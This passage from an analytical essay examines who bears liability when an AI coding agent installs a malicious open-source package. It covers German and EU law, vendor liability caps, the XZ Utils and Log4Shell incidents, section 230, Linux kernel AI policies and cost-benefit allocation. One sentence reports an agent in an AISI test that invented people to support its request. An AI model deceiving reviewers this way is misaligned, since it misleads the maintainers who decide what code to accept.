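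A German court strikes out an excessive clause and applies the ordinary statute, rather than trimming the clause to what the law would have allowed. The MIT disclaimer, which has no exceptions, is therefore very probably invalid in Germany. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" does not reliably save a clause, because German courts expect standard terms to state their limits plainly to the customer. The Apache licence's reference to deliberate and grossly negligent acts is clearer, but it may still not be clear enough for a German court.

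A volunteer who loses the protection of the disclaimer may still face little liability. Many German lawyers treat free software as a gift, and a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence. Germany's highest civil court applied this rule in 1984, after a maker of potato products gave a farmer its leftover pulp and his bulls fell ill from eating it. The rule also applied to the farmer's tort claim, because the gift itself caused the harm. By analogy, a company that downloaded a free library could not recover from its author for ordinary carelessness. The analogy does not extend to a tool vendor that charges a subscription.

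A vendor's twelve-month cap would also be open to challenge in Germany, but business customers may be unable to rely on these rules. Anthropic's contract with them selects Irish law and arbitration in Dublin, and courts usually respect such a choice between companies. Consumers keep the mandatory protection of the country where they live.

### The directive's two rules

Under the EU's new product liability directive (recital 56 and the article it explains), a company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured individual. A downstream company's terms of sale therefore cannot reduce a European consumer's claim, even if the consumer read and accepted them.

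The directive treats claims between companies differently. Under Recital 54, a small software maker and the company that integrates its software can agree that the integrator will not seek recourse against the maker after compensating a consumer. A maker is small if it and its linked companies together have fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The integrator remains fully liable to the consumer.

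This waiver is meant for firms such as a ten-person company that sells a paid library to a car maker. It makes little difference in the running example, because the directive already exempts the volunteers who wrote the library and the leading model providers are far too large to qualify. The directive does not expressly forbid a larger company from negotiating the same waiver. It leaves recourse mainly to national law, so a court could either enforce a large provider's waiver as ordinary freedom of contract or infer that lawmakers meant to allow it only for small firms.

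### Following the loss through the contracts

Suppose one European downstream company sold the infected program to all 2,000 consumers, the library has an MIT licence, and the new directive applies. The consumers claim their $1 million from the company, which cannot use its terms to refuse to pay. The company has also lost $225,000 itself.

The company then seeks compensation from the volunteer behind the library, but it paid nothing for the code and got no warranty. If the disclaimer holds, the company recovers nothing. Even if a German court strikes the disclaimer out, the company still has to prove gross negligence and then collect the money from a volunteer. The other 39 companies face the same obstacles in recovering their $225,000 each.

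The developer pays $20 a month for an individual subscription on American terms. If somebody does win a judgment against the developer, the most the developer can recover from the vendor under Anthropic's or Anysphere's cap is $120, the total of six months of payments. That is about six cents for each of the 2,040 victims. A business plan raises the figure, but an employer with 50 developers at $100 a month each still pays only $60,000 a year, or 0.6% of the $10 million loss.

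If the consumers sued Anthropic directly, the developer might even have to pay Anthropic. Anthropic's American consumer terms, which cover the $20-a-month plan, would let it ask the developer to cover the claim. The developer would have a defence, because California courts do not readily read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence.

The last contract is between the tool vendor and the model provider. If the vendor has paid the developer only $120, it has little loss to pass on to the provider. The contract becomes important when victims sue the vendor directly and win. Under a twelve-month cap, a vendor that spent $600,000 on model access in the previous year could recover at most that amount, or 6% of the total loss. If the vendor had spent $20 million, the cap would exceed the whole loss, but it might still recover little because the provider promised almost nothing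 about the output and excluded indirect losses, which may include damages the vendor has paid to outsiders.

The vendor could be worse off with OpenAI as the provider. Under the May 2025 agreement, a business customer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's own applications, which include a coding assistant built on OpenAI's model. The liability cap does not apply to this indemnity. European consumers might win claims against OpenAI as the maker of a defective component, and OpenAI could then try to recover the money from the vendor. Anthropic's business terms are narrower and mainly require the customer to cover claims about the data it supplies or its breaches of the usage rules.

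Unless an insurer pays, each of the forty companies is therefore likely to bear its own $225,000 loss. In the EU, the downstream company bears the consumers' $1 million loss. In the United States, the consumers may bear much of it themselves if the terms they clicked on are enforceable.

The European company's one good way around the contracts is to seek recourse from the assistant's vendor for a share of the $1 million. It can do this if the assistant was a defective product, because the vendor was then also liable to the consumers. The vendor's liability cap doesn't apply to this claim, because it limits what the vendor owes its customer, the developer.

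## The responsibility of unpaid maintainers and code hosts

A disclaimer in a licence matters only if the volunteer who maintains the code would otherwise be liable. In the running example, an unpaid maintainer merged the change into the library, and the code host distributed it for free. Courts have said very little about what either owes to strangers who install the library.

### XZ Utils and Log4Shell

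In 2021 someone using the name JiaT75, or Jia Tan, began contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool that Lasse Collin maintained alone as a hobby. According to Choi, other accounts, such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, pressed Collin in 2022 to hand over control. Collin gave in, and in January 2023 JiaT75 gained the right to change the project directly. In February 2024 JiaT75 issued a routine-looking update containing a hidden backdoor, which was about to reach major versions of Linux such as Debian and Red Hat. Security researchers suspect that a hacking group invented Jia Tan.

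Andres Freund discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. Freund was a software engineer at Microsoft, though Choi calls him another unpaid hobbyist.

It is hard to call Collin careless, because JiaT75 had done about two years of apparently good work, more than many projects ask of a new maintainer. The attacker had also hidden parts of the backdoor in compressed test files and in the release package, where someone reading the ordinary source code would not have seen them.

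Log4Shell was an accidental flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to log events. In 2013 the project accepted an outsider's proposal for a feature that let log entries look up information on other computers. This allowed anyone who could get a specially written line of text into a log, for instance by typing it into a chat box, to make the server download and run their code. The flaw became public in December 2021. Choi quotes a claim that nearly half of the world's corporate networks were successfully attacked within five days. That is probably too high, since a similar figure from the security firm Check Point counted attempted attacks.

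A claimant would have a better case against Log4j's developers than against Collin, because an expert could have challenged the questionable design that let logged text trigger a download. But two unfunded volunteers had written the module, and large security companies were using it. The project also released fixes within days. The US cybersecurity agency still listed Log4Shell among the 15 most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2023. By then, the companies that had not updated were more at fault than the volunteers.

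### Whether a gift removes the duty of care

In American law, providing something for free generally doesn't remove liability for negligence. A person who volunteers to help a stranger must still take reasonable care. Under the 1965 Restatement, a manufacturer that gives a product away in the course of its business has the same liability for negligence as if it had sold the product. Strict product liability is different, because it applies to sellers.

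Massachusetts gave charities immunity from tort liability in 1876, and about forty states eventually did the same. Most courts and legislatures abandoned the rule from the 1940s onward, partly because charities could by then buy cheap liability insurance. That reason does not apply to someone who maintains a software library at weekends and has no such insurance.

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers from claims of ordinary negligence, but only if they work for a nonprofit organisation or a public body. Log4j belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, so its American volunteers could probably rely on the act. The maintainer in the running example could not, because they don't work for any organisation. The act therefore gives the least protection to people who maintain a project alone, even though they have the least help checking what they merge.

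No American court appears to have held an unpaid maintainer liable for bad code. The rule against recovering pure economic loss probably explains part of this.

### The case for an exemption

Most people who write about software liability want to exempt volunteers. Choi cites a 2024 review of the legal literature that found no article in favour of holding open-source developers liable. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable for poor security, but not the open-source developers whose components those companies use.

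The economic argument against holding volunteers liable starts with how much others gain from their work. Choi cites an estimate that rewriting widely used open-source software would cost about $4 billion, while the software is worth $8.8 trillion to the companies that use it. The second figure is surely inflated, because it assumes that each company would otherwise have to replace the code itself. Even so, volunteers receive almost none of the benefit. A small risk of losing their savings could outweigh whatever they get from the work, and they can stop at any time. In 2016, one programmer broke many other projects by withdrawing a tiny package from npm.

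Volunteers might quit if they faced liability, but how readily is uncertain. When GitHub began requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, some developers of popular projects threatened to quit. GitHub later reported that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had complied. The objectors were evidently not typical, but compliance with a login step that takes a few seconds may not predict how volunteers would react if they could lose their house in a lawsuit.

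Defenders of an exemption also argue that publishing source code is free expression. In the 1990s, after the government tried to restrict the publication of encryption programs, American courts began to accept that the First Amendment gives source code some protection. Choi replies that most courts have found this protection weak, because code also does things when a computer runs it. That seems right for malicious code, since a consumer who sues over deleted files is complaining about what the program did and would have the same complaint if nobody had ever read the code.

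### Choi's comparison with food and blood

Choi's main answer to the argument from charity is that American law has already dealt with dangerous gifts. California passed a law protecting food donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. Congress added a federal act in 1996. None of these laws gives complete immunity. The federal act protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they cause injury through gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

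Blood is at least as valuable to society as open-source code, and for years no test could guarantee that blood was free of infection. Almost every state therefore barred strict liability for contaminated blood but still allowed negligence claims. Choi concludes that lawmakers can value a gift highly and still require some care from the people who supply it.

Even so, Choi's *Tainted Source Code* recommends a more lenient standard than ordinary negligence for code donors. This would be either gross negligence, as for donated food, or professional negligence, which judges people by the accepted practice of their field. The choice depends partly on whether the main problem is too much bad code or too few good maintainers. Choi sees both problems, and considers donated blood a closer comparison than donated food.

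Under a gross negligence rule, the maintainer in the running example would probably not be liable for overlooking one package in a long list, but a maintainer who gave a stranger full control of a widely used library might be. Outcomes under the professional standard are harder to predict because projects' customs differ, and a court would have to decide which ones count. Debian requires new developers to find a mentor and meet an existing member in person, while JavaScript projects often grant access freely.

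The history of blood products also raises doubt about the professional standard. A cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma existed by the late 1960s, but the industry did not commonly use it until the early 1980s. Some courts later stopped accepting industry custom as a complete defence, after evidence that blood banks had ignored available safeguards. If common practices in software are equally poor, a rule that defers to custom would protect those who follow them.

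The comparison is weakest for individual donors. People harmed by contaminated blood mostly sued blood banks and hospitals, and seldom the donors. A 2006 article that Choi cites found no documented lawsuit against a food donor before or after the federal act. These precedents show that legislators were unwilling to grant complete immunity, but they offer little evidence of what happens when individual donors face a real threat of being sued.

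Most volunteers could not pay anyway. If the maintainer in the running example paid their entire savings of $50,000 to the 2,000 consumers, each would receive $25 towards an average loss of $500. If the forty companies could claim too, the same savings would cover half a cent of every dollar lost. Choi accepts that many contributors have no assets or are beyond a court's reach. *Tainted Source Code* argues that liability would still discourage careless amateurs and encourage the people who do most of the work to become more professional.

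Holding maintainers liable might make shared software less safe. Liability would worry identifiable people with a salary and a home, many of them experienced engineers, much more than anonymous contributors or students with few assets. It would also have given Collin, who was already under pressure, another reason to hand XZ Utils to an eager stranger. Limiting liability to gross negligence reduces this risk, but a volunteer may not trust a legal distinction that takes a trial to apply.

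Chinmayi Sharma, an American law professor, places more responsibility on the companies that use free code. In *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (2023), she argues that any number of people can copy a program without using it up, but its maintainers' time is limited, and companies that take the code and contribute nothing exhaust that time. On this view, the Log4Shell vulnerability happened because profitable companies relied on a few volunteers without supporting them. Sharma also points out that neither the maintainers nor the users of a project know everywhere its code is running, so maintainers cannot privately warn the people affected by a flaw.

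Sharma's account fits Log4Shell better than Choi's. Threatening Log4j's volunteers with lawsuits would not have given them more time to review the code, but money or staff from the companies that used it might have. Choi's best reply is that maintainers often know better than anyone how their code works and fails, so a company that inspects the finished product cannot fully replace their care. This supports keeping some duty on maintainers, but the companies could still be required to pay for most of the work.

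### Duties for hosts and protection for research

Choi expects more from imposing duties on the large code hosts. A host would have its own duty of care, for example to verify identities, scan for vulnerabilities and generate lists of components, but would not automatically be liable for its users' mistakes. The standard could be stricter for a commercial host than for a volunteer one. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and can pay for such measures, but PyPI belongs to a nonprofit foundation, and a rule designed for GitHub could force a smaller host to shut down.

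Choi claims substantial evidence that identification deters code poisoning, but the sources cited mostly concern stolen accounts and general arguments against anonymity. A second login step makes it harder to steal a real maintainer's account, but JiaT75 used their own account. A well-funded group could also forge identity papers or pay somebody who has real ones. Identity checks would do more against criminals who register hundreds of package names, because each new account would take them money or effort.

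The proposal that hosts require more than one maintainer for critical projects could help attackers. XZ Utils's second maintainer was the attacker, and a deadline for finding one would have strengthened Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens's case for adding him. The concern behind the proposal is still reasonable, because more than 60% of projects have only one or two developers and about 18% stop being maintained in any given year. Choi's milder alternative is for hosts to flag projects at risk of becoming inactive or abandoned. That would at least let companies decide whether to help, though it would also help attackers find targets.

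The last part of Choi's plan is a safe harbour, or conditional protection from liability, for academic and scientific code. Researchers publish code so that others can check their results, and much of it was never meant to run in a product. Choi would have them put it on sites reserved for research so that companies don't use it by accident.

Researchers may dislike this, since they use GitHub so that other people can easily find and run their work. Choi also suggests that code could lose its academic status once it is widely used. A researcher could then become liable because strangers ignored a warning not to use the code commercially. It would be fairer to make the protection depend on how the researcher presented the code.

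### Tulip Trading and the duty to act

These arguments mostly concern people who did something badly, but a maintainer may also fail to act, for example by abandoning a library or leaving a reported flaw unfixed. Common-law courts seldom require people to rescue strangers, but in *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* (2023) the English Court of Appeal let a claim proceed which argued that software developers had a duty to act.

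Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said it had lost the private keys to bitcoin worth several billion dollars in a hack. It sued developers of four bitcoin networks, arguing that they had to write a software patch to restore its access. The developers replied that they were a shifting group of mostly unpaid contributors with no such power over the networks. A High Court judge found no serious issue to try.

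The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the developers had arguably taken on a role making decisions on behalf of owners who had entrusted their property to them. That could make them fiduciaries, people who must act loyally in someone else's interest, and their duty might include changing the code to protect an owner. The court acknowledged that this would be a significant development of the law, and it decided only that the claim should go to trial. Tulip dropped the case before trial in 2024, after another judge had rejected Wright's claim to have invented Bitcoin.

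The decision is therefore a weak precedent for suing the maintainer in the running example. Bitcoin owners cannot protect their property without the network's software, which Tulip said a few developers controlled, but a company that uses an open-source library can copy, repair or replace it without anyone's permission. The argument would be stronger against someone who alone can publish updates that thousands of computers install automatically, as Collin and later JiaT75 could. Even then, a court would have to greatly extend the duty of loyalty, from people who look after someone's property to people who publish a file that others download.

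### The exemption in EU law

Under recital 14 of the European Union's new product liability directive, strict liability does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Neither contributing to such software nor making it available on an open repository counts as putting it on the market. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects, but the volunteers who wrote it cannot.

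In the running example, this protects both the developer and the maintainer, which is sensible because the downstream company chose the library and earns money from it.

The limits of the exemption are less clear, and Kiefer notes in *Software providers beware* that lawyers are still debating them. Software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than improving security or compatibility. Under recital 26, a company that supplies a product free of charge can still be acting commercially, so a start-up that gives away an open-source coding assistant to attract customers for a paid version would probably fall outside the exemption. The recitals do not mention donations to maintainers, but a court would probably borrow the rule in the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, which treat donations as non-commercial if the recipient does not intend to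 make a profit.

The exemption also leaves a gap in liability when users get software directly from volunteers. If a consumer downloads a free photo program from a volunteer project and it deletes their photos, they have no commercial manufacturer of that program to sue. If an AI assistant introduced the malicious code, its vendor may be the only remaining defendant under the directive, since the vendor sells a product of its own.

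A maintainer who falls outside the directive may still be liable under national law. Recital 9 leaves national rules on fault in place, so a consumer could sue a careless maintainer under French or German negligence law, although a German court might apply the more lenient standard for gifts.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a separate category, open-source software stewards, for organisations that support open-source projects. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular free software intended for commercial use. The Apache Software Foundation appears to fit that definition, but Collin would not because an individual cannot be a steward.

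A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report actively exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop. Like most of the act, these duties apply from December 2027. Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure but cannot fine it. These rules are much lighter than those for manufacturers, and they do not create a right to compensation. A claimant might still cite a steward's neglect of its own policy as evidence of carelessness.

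The law treats code hosts similarly. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting free software does not by itself count as selling it. Kiefer notes that online platforms can be liable under the product liability directive as a last resort, when no manufacturer, importer or other responsible business is available in the EU. But this applies to platforms where consumers buy from traders, and downloading a free package from npm is not a purchase. The EU's Digital Services Act also protects a host from liability for illegal material that its users upload, unless the host learns of it and fails to act promptly. A host that ignored a specific report of a malicious package would lose that protection.

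### Section 230 and code hosts

American hosts have a stronger defence. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody may treat the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. Congress wrote the section with message boards in mind, but a federal appeals court applied it to harmful software in *Green v. America Online* (2003). John Green complained that another user had sent him a program that froze his computer. The court held that the program was "information" and that AOL was not liable for failing to stop it.

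If that reasoning holds, GitHub or npm can defeat a claim that it should have found and removed a malicious package. The protection applies even if the host knew about the package, which makes it broader than the European rule. It has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, but a negligence claim falls under neither.

More recently, courts have allowed some claims about how a company designed its service. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a car crash that killed their sons, alleging that a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned the feature and did not require Snapchat to edit anyone's messages. Another federal court has held that section 230 does not cover a failure to secure software against intruders.

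A claimant could use these decisions if a host's poor login security let an attacker publish malware through a maintainer's account. A claim that the host should have verified its users' identities is less promising, since most courts have held that section 230 bars such claims. Choi thinks code hosts might be an exception, because people run code more than they read it, but *Green* weighs against this view. A claimant who gets past section 230 must still show a duty of care and a loss that negligence law compensates.

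Section 230 may also help the maintainer, because it protects users of online services as well as providers. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the editor of an email newsletter did not become the author of a stranger's message by choosing it and making small changes before sending it to subscribers. A maintainer who merges a stranger's pull request does something very similar. But in 2024 another appeals court treated TikTok's selection of videos to recommend as TikTok's own expression, which section 230 did not protect. A court that followed this approach might regard a release as the maintainer's own work. No court appears to have decided whether section 230 protects a maintainer who merges someone else's code.

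### Whether Section 230 covers what an assistant writes

Section 230 does not protect anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information at issue. A coding assistant composes its answer, so its vendor seems at least partly responsible for creating it. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting other people's material and would not be protected. His remark was not a ruling, but it fits the statute's wording.

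The vendor could argue that a model only rearranges what others have written, or that the developer's request supplied the idea. Either argument might work if the assistant copied a passage word for word and named its source, but is much less convincing when the assistant writes a new function or makes up a package name.

In the running example, a stranger wrote the malicious package, so the vendor would have a better argument that the harmful information came from somebody else. The claimant should then focus on what the agent did. If the agent installed an unknown package without checking it, the claim concerns an action by the vendor's product, which is closer to *Lemmon* than to a complaint about publishing. GitHub could therefore be protected for hosting the package but not for a Copilot agent that installed it.

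### How projects assign responsibility

Courts have been slow to reach these questions, but projects have written their own rules. The best known are the Linux kernel's, which govern the core of the Linux operating system. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's maintainers discussed AI at a meeting in late 2025 and agreed that a human must be accountable for every change. The written policy followed with Linux 7.0.

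The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that accompanies every contribution. The person who submits the change must add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. When an assistant finds a bug, the document also forbids the assistant to send anything itself. The project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* add that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers may ask for extra testing of tool-generated contributions or reject them outright.

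The kernel project has been less consistent about recording which assistant someone used. Under the Linux kernel 7.0 rule, contributors were to name the tool and the model version in an "Assisted-by" line. In July 2026 Corbet, in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing both with "LLM" (large language model). The November version of the rule has no such line, although contributors should still disclose their tools under the general guidelines. Omitting the line may save maintainers some tedious work, but it removes evidence that a victim could have used to identify the vendor.

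Other projects refuse AI-written code or restrict it heavily. In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with the help of AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. According to It's FOSS, NetBSD, another operating system, requires written approval from its core developers for such code. In 2025, the maintainers of QEMU, a program for running one computer system inside another, decided to decline AI-generated contributions because they doubted that anyone could vouch for their copyright status.

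Bans are hard to enforce because many agents leave no trace in the code's history, but a ban could still matter in court. A developer who hid their use of an assistant from Gentoo would struggle to argue that the maintainer had accepted the risk. The ban could also count against a maintainer who knew about the assistant and merged the code anyway. A ban is useless against an agent like the one in the AISI test, which invented people to support its request.

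### What a sign-off is worth in court

The "Signed-off-by" line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that kernel developers adopted after the company SCO claimed in the early 2000s that Linux contained its code. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence, and accept that the record of the contribution will remain public. The certificate does not mention whether the code is safe or has been read by anyone. The foundation stresses that the certificate is a statement by one person and not a contract.

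A company harmed by signed-off code therefore cannot sue the signer for breaking a promise. It might argue that the signer assumed responsibility for the code, which in English law can create a duty to prevent purely financial loss. In the leading case, *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable report about a client. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create such a duty, but ruled against the agency because the bank had given its report "without responsibility". An open-source licence contains a similar disclaimer, which would probably defeat the company's claim too.

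The kernel's requirement that contributors take "full responsibility" is stronger language, but it sets the project's expectations of them and is not a promise to the public. Reading it as a promise to compensate millions of users would surprise people who have signed off changes, and many would stop contributing.

A sign-off is more useful as evidence. It identifies someone who submitted the code, and it can also identify the kernel maintainers who passed the change along, because they add their own lines. A claimant could also use the kernel's rule to show what careful contributors are supposed to do. A contributor who signed off an assistant's change and later admitted never having read it could hardly argue that nobody expected a review, although the claimant would still have to prove causation.

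A sign-off helps assign liability only if the name on it belongs to a real person. JiaT75, the account that added a backdoor to XZ Utils, could have signed off on every change without identifying anyone who could pay damages.

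## Dividing liability by who can prevent harm most cheaply

Under the rules described so far, the victims in the running example would bear most of the $10 million loss. Economists judge such an outcome mainly by its effect on future behaviour. A company that expects to pay for a harm will try to prevent it if prevention costs less. On this view, liability should fall where it leads to the cheapest prevention.

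### Hand's formula and Calabresi's question

The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a deckhand and a harbourmaster working on a row of barges in New York failed to secure the *Anna C* properly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard the barge to notice the leak because the man in charge of it had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

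The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided *The T.J. Hooper*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that tugs were constantly moving barges around a crowded wartime harbour, and concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours. The owner recovered only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

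The formula explains why two equally large disasters can deserve different treatment. Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) compares the CrowdStrike outage with NotPetya, malware that Russian-backed hackers inserted into accounting software made by the Ukrainian firm Linkos Group in 2017. Each cost about $10 billion. CrowdStrike could have sent its update to a few customers first at very little cost. Musser believes that Linkos almost certainly could not have kept such capable attackers out. This may be too generous to Linkos, since the head of Ukraine's cyber police said at the time that the firm had ignored repeated warnings.

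The cost of precautions (B) can also change quickly. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that automated tools have made it cheap to find vulnerabilities, so failing to look for them is harder to excuse than it was a few years ago. But no rule requires a vendor to disclose a flaw it has found until an outsider sees someone exploiting it, so a claimant may never learn that the vendor knew about it.

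Hand's formula tests one party at a time, but Guido Calabresi, an American law professor and later a judge, asked which of several parties should pay. According to Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, Calabresi argued in his 1970 book that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, of avoiding them and of running the legal system. A useful shortcut is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, meaning the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

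In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff turned this into a test for strict liability. A court would decide only who was in the best position to weigh the costs and act on the result, and would leave that party to work out which precautions were worthwhile. This is attractive for software because a vendor knows far more than a judge about how much its checks cost and what they catch. But the relevant knowledge may be divided among several parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system, while companies further up the supply chain may know of weaknesses that users don't.

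Posner, a judge and long-standing critic of the book, objects that Calabresi dismissed negligence law as "absurd" without studying how it worked. Later research found that negligence law does reduce accidents.

### The running example in numbers

All the figures for probability and prevention costs that follow are invented. Suppose that, without precautions, the accident in the running example has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year. Four precautions are available, and each halves whatever risk remains:

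- The vendor has its assistant check new packages, for $20,000 a year.
- The developer reviews every change carefully, for $40,000.
- The maintainer carries out a second review, for $30,000 worth of unpaid time.
- The forty companies scan the library before installing it, for $5,000 each, or $200,000 in total.

The vendor's check is worthwhile because it costs $20,000 and removes $100,000 of expected loss. The developer's review is also worthwhile, because it costs $40,000 and saves $50,000, half of the remaining expected loss. The maintainer's review costs $30,000 and would save $100,000 on its own, but after the other two it saves only $25,000, which is less than it costs. The forty scans would cost $200,000 and save only $100,000, even if nobody else did anything.

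| Precautions taken | Their yearly cost | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Vendor | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Vendor and developer | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Vendor and maintainer | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Vendor, developer and maintainer | $90,000 | $25,000 | $115,000 |
| All four | $290,000 | $12,500 | $302,500 |

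The cheapest combination is the vendor's check and the maintainer's review. A court that applied Hand's formula to each party in the order the code reached them would instead require the developer's review, because it is still worth its cost after the vendor's check, and then excuse the maintainer. This would cost $10,000 a year more.

That is no reason to sue the volunteer maintainer, because the developer's employer could pay the maintainer $35,000 to do the second review. The employer would spend $5,000 less than on its own review, and the maintainer would earn $5,000 more than the time is worth. Sharma's argument that companies should support the projects they use fits these numbers better than a threat of liability does.

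If AI brought the price of a scan below $625 per company, the forty scans would become worthwhile even after the vendor's check and the maintainer's review.

### Negligence, strict liability and the amount of activity

Even the cheapest combination leaves an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The victims bear this loss under a negligence rule, and a defendant bears it under strict liability.

Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that strict liability influences how much people do something (their activity level) as well as how carefully they do it. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no reason to consider whether a trip is worth the risk to pedestrians. If careful taxi firms do not pay for the pedestrians they hit, fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Strict liability adds the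 cost of the remaining harm to the fare, which reduces the number of trips and therefore accidents.

How much people use coding assistants matters because agents have greatly increased the amount of code being written. A vendor that had to pay for harm that precautions didn't prevent would raise its price, and customers would use agents less for work of little value. But open-source code benefits many people who pay nothing for it, so a higher price could discourage useful contributions along with risky ones. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

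Victims also choose how much of an activity to engage in. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability with a defence against careless victims is still better than negligence when restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. That seems true in the running example, because consumers can hardly reduce their use of a library they have never heard of.

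American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2019), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because it exempts common dangers such as hunting and construction. AI-assisted coding is now common too, so courts would usually exempt it. Even without that requirement, a court might not consider it dangerous enough, because bad code seldom injures anyone.

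### Defendants who cannot pay and victims who do not sue

These incentives disappear if the party that should take care does not expect to pay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether defendants can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

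Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough money to pay damages. Such a defendant ignores any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem especially acute among young AI companies. In the running example, a maintainer with $50,000 in savings who does $30,000 worth of work to cut the risk from 2% to 1% reduces their own expected loss by $500. A start-up vendor with $1 million in assets gains $10,000 from a check that costs it $20,000, so it will skip the check, even though running it would save other people $100,000. Only a vendor with more than $2 million to lose has a financial reason to run the check.

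A contractual cap on liability can leave a rich company with as little incentive to prevent harm as a company too poor to pay the damages. A model provider that owes a vendor at most twelve months' fees has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the vendor's losses, however large the provider's revenue.

The rule against recovering pure economic loss weakens incentives in the same way. If it blocks the forty companies' $9 million claim, the vendor faces only the consumers' $1 million. Its expected liability falls from $200,000 a year to $20,000, and the check saves it only $10,000. If only one consumer in ten sues to recover $500, the saving falls to $1,000. Apart from concern for its reputation, the rule removes the vendor's financial reason to take the most worthwhile precaution in the example.

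Regulation can help here because a fine does not depend on anyone suing. But officials have to know which checks are worthwhile, and the vendor usually knows this better than they do.

Musser nevertheless wants to allow claims only by people who have a contract with the software's developer, or a relationship close to one, so that a single mistake does not ruin a firm. That would exclude the consumers and most of the forty companies, which would remove nearly all of the vendor's incentive to run the check. A limit on total damages seems a better way to protect firms from ruin. With a $3 million limit, the check would cost the vendor $20,000 and still save it $30,000.

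### Checks that serve millions, and victims who can help themselves

In the example, the vendor's check protects only one library, but a vendor with millions of users has to build the check only once. If it protected a hundred similar libraries, it would cost $200 per library and still save $100,000 on each. Reviewers have to repeat their work for every project and every change. Choi's case for imposing duties on code hosts relies partly on the same economy of scale.

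Some of the cost does grow with the number of users. If false alarms wasted one minute a year for each of a million developers, the total loss would be almost 17,000 hours, worth about $1 million at $60 an hour. The check would still be worthwhile, because it would save ten times that amount across a hundred libraries. A check that interrupted developers every day would not be worthwhile.

Victims can sometimes protect themselves cheaply too. In *Carroll Towing*, the court reduced the award of a victim who had left its barge unattended. A full scan is too expensive for most of the forty companies, since each has an expected loss of only $4,500 a year. But waiting a day before installing an update might cost only $50, and if it halved the risk that remained after the vendor's check and the maintainer's review, it would save each company about $560. A court could reasonably reduce the damages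 of a company that did not wait, unless the update fixed an urgent flaw.

A single downstream company may have more at stake if it sold the library to all 2,000 consumers and must compensate them, because its expected loss is then $24,500. A $5,000 scan would save the company more than it costs, even after the vendor's check, but not after both the vendor's check and the maintainer's review. The EU's rule requiring this compensation therefore gives the company a reason to inspect what it sells when nobody upstream has done so.

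### When precautions depend on each other

Precautions do not always combine as simply as in the example. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian uses city walls to distinguish three cases. If several people build one wall together, its strength depends on their total effort. If each builds a separate stretch, attackers will choose the lowest, so the city's safety depends on that stretch. If each builds a complete wall around the city, its safety depends only on the best wall.

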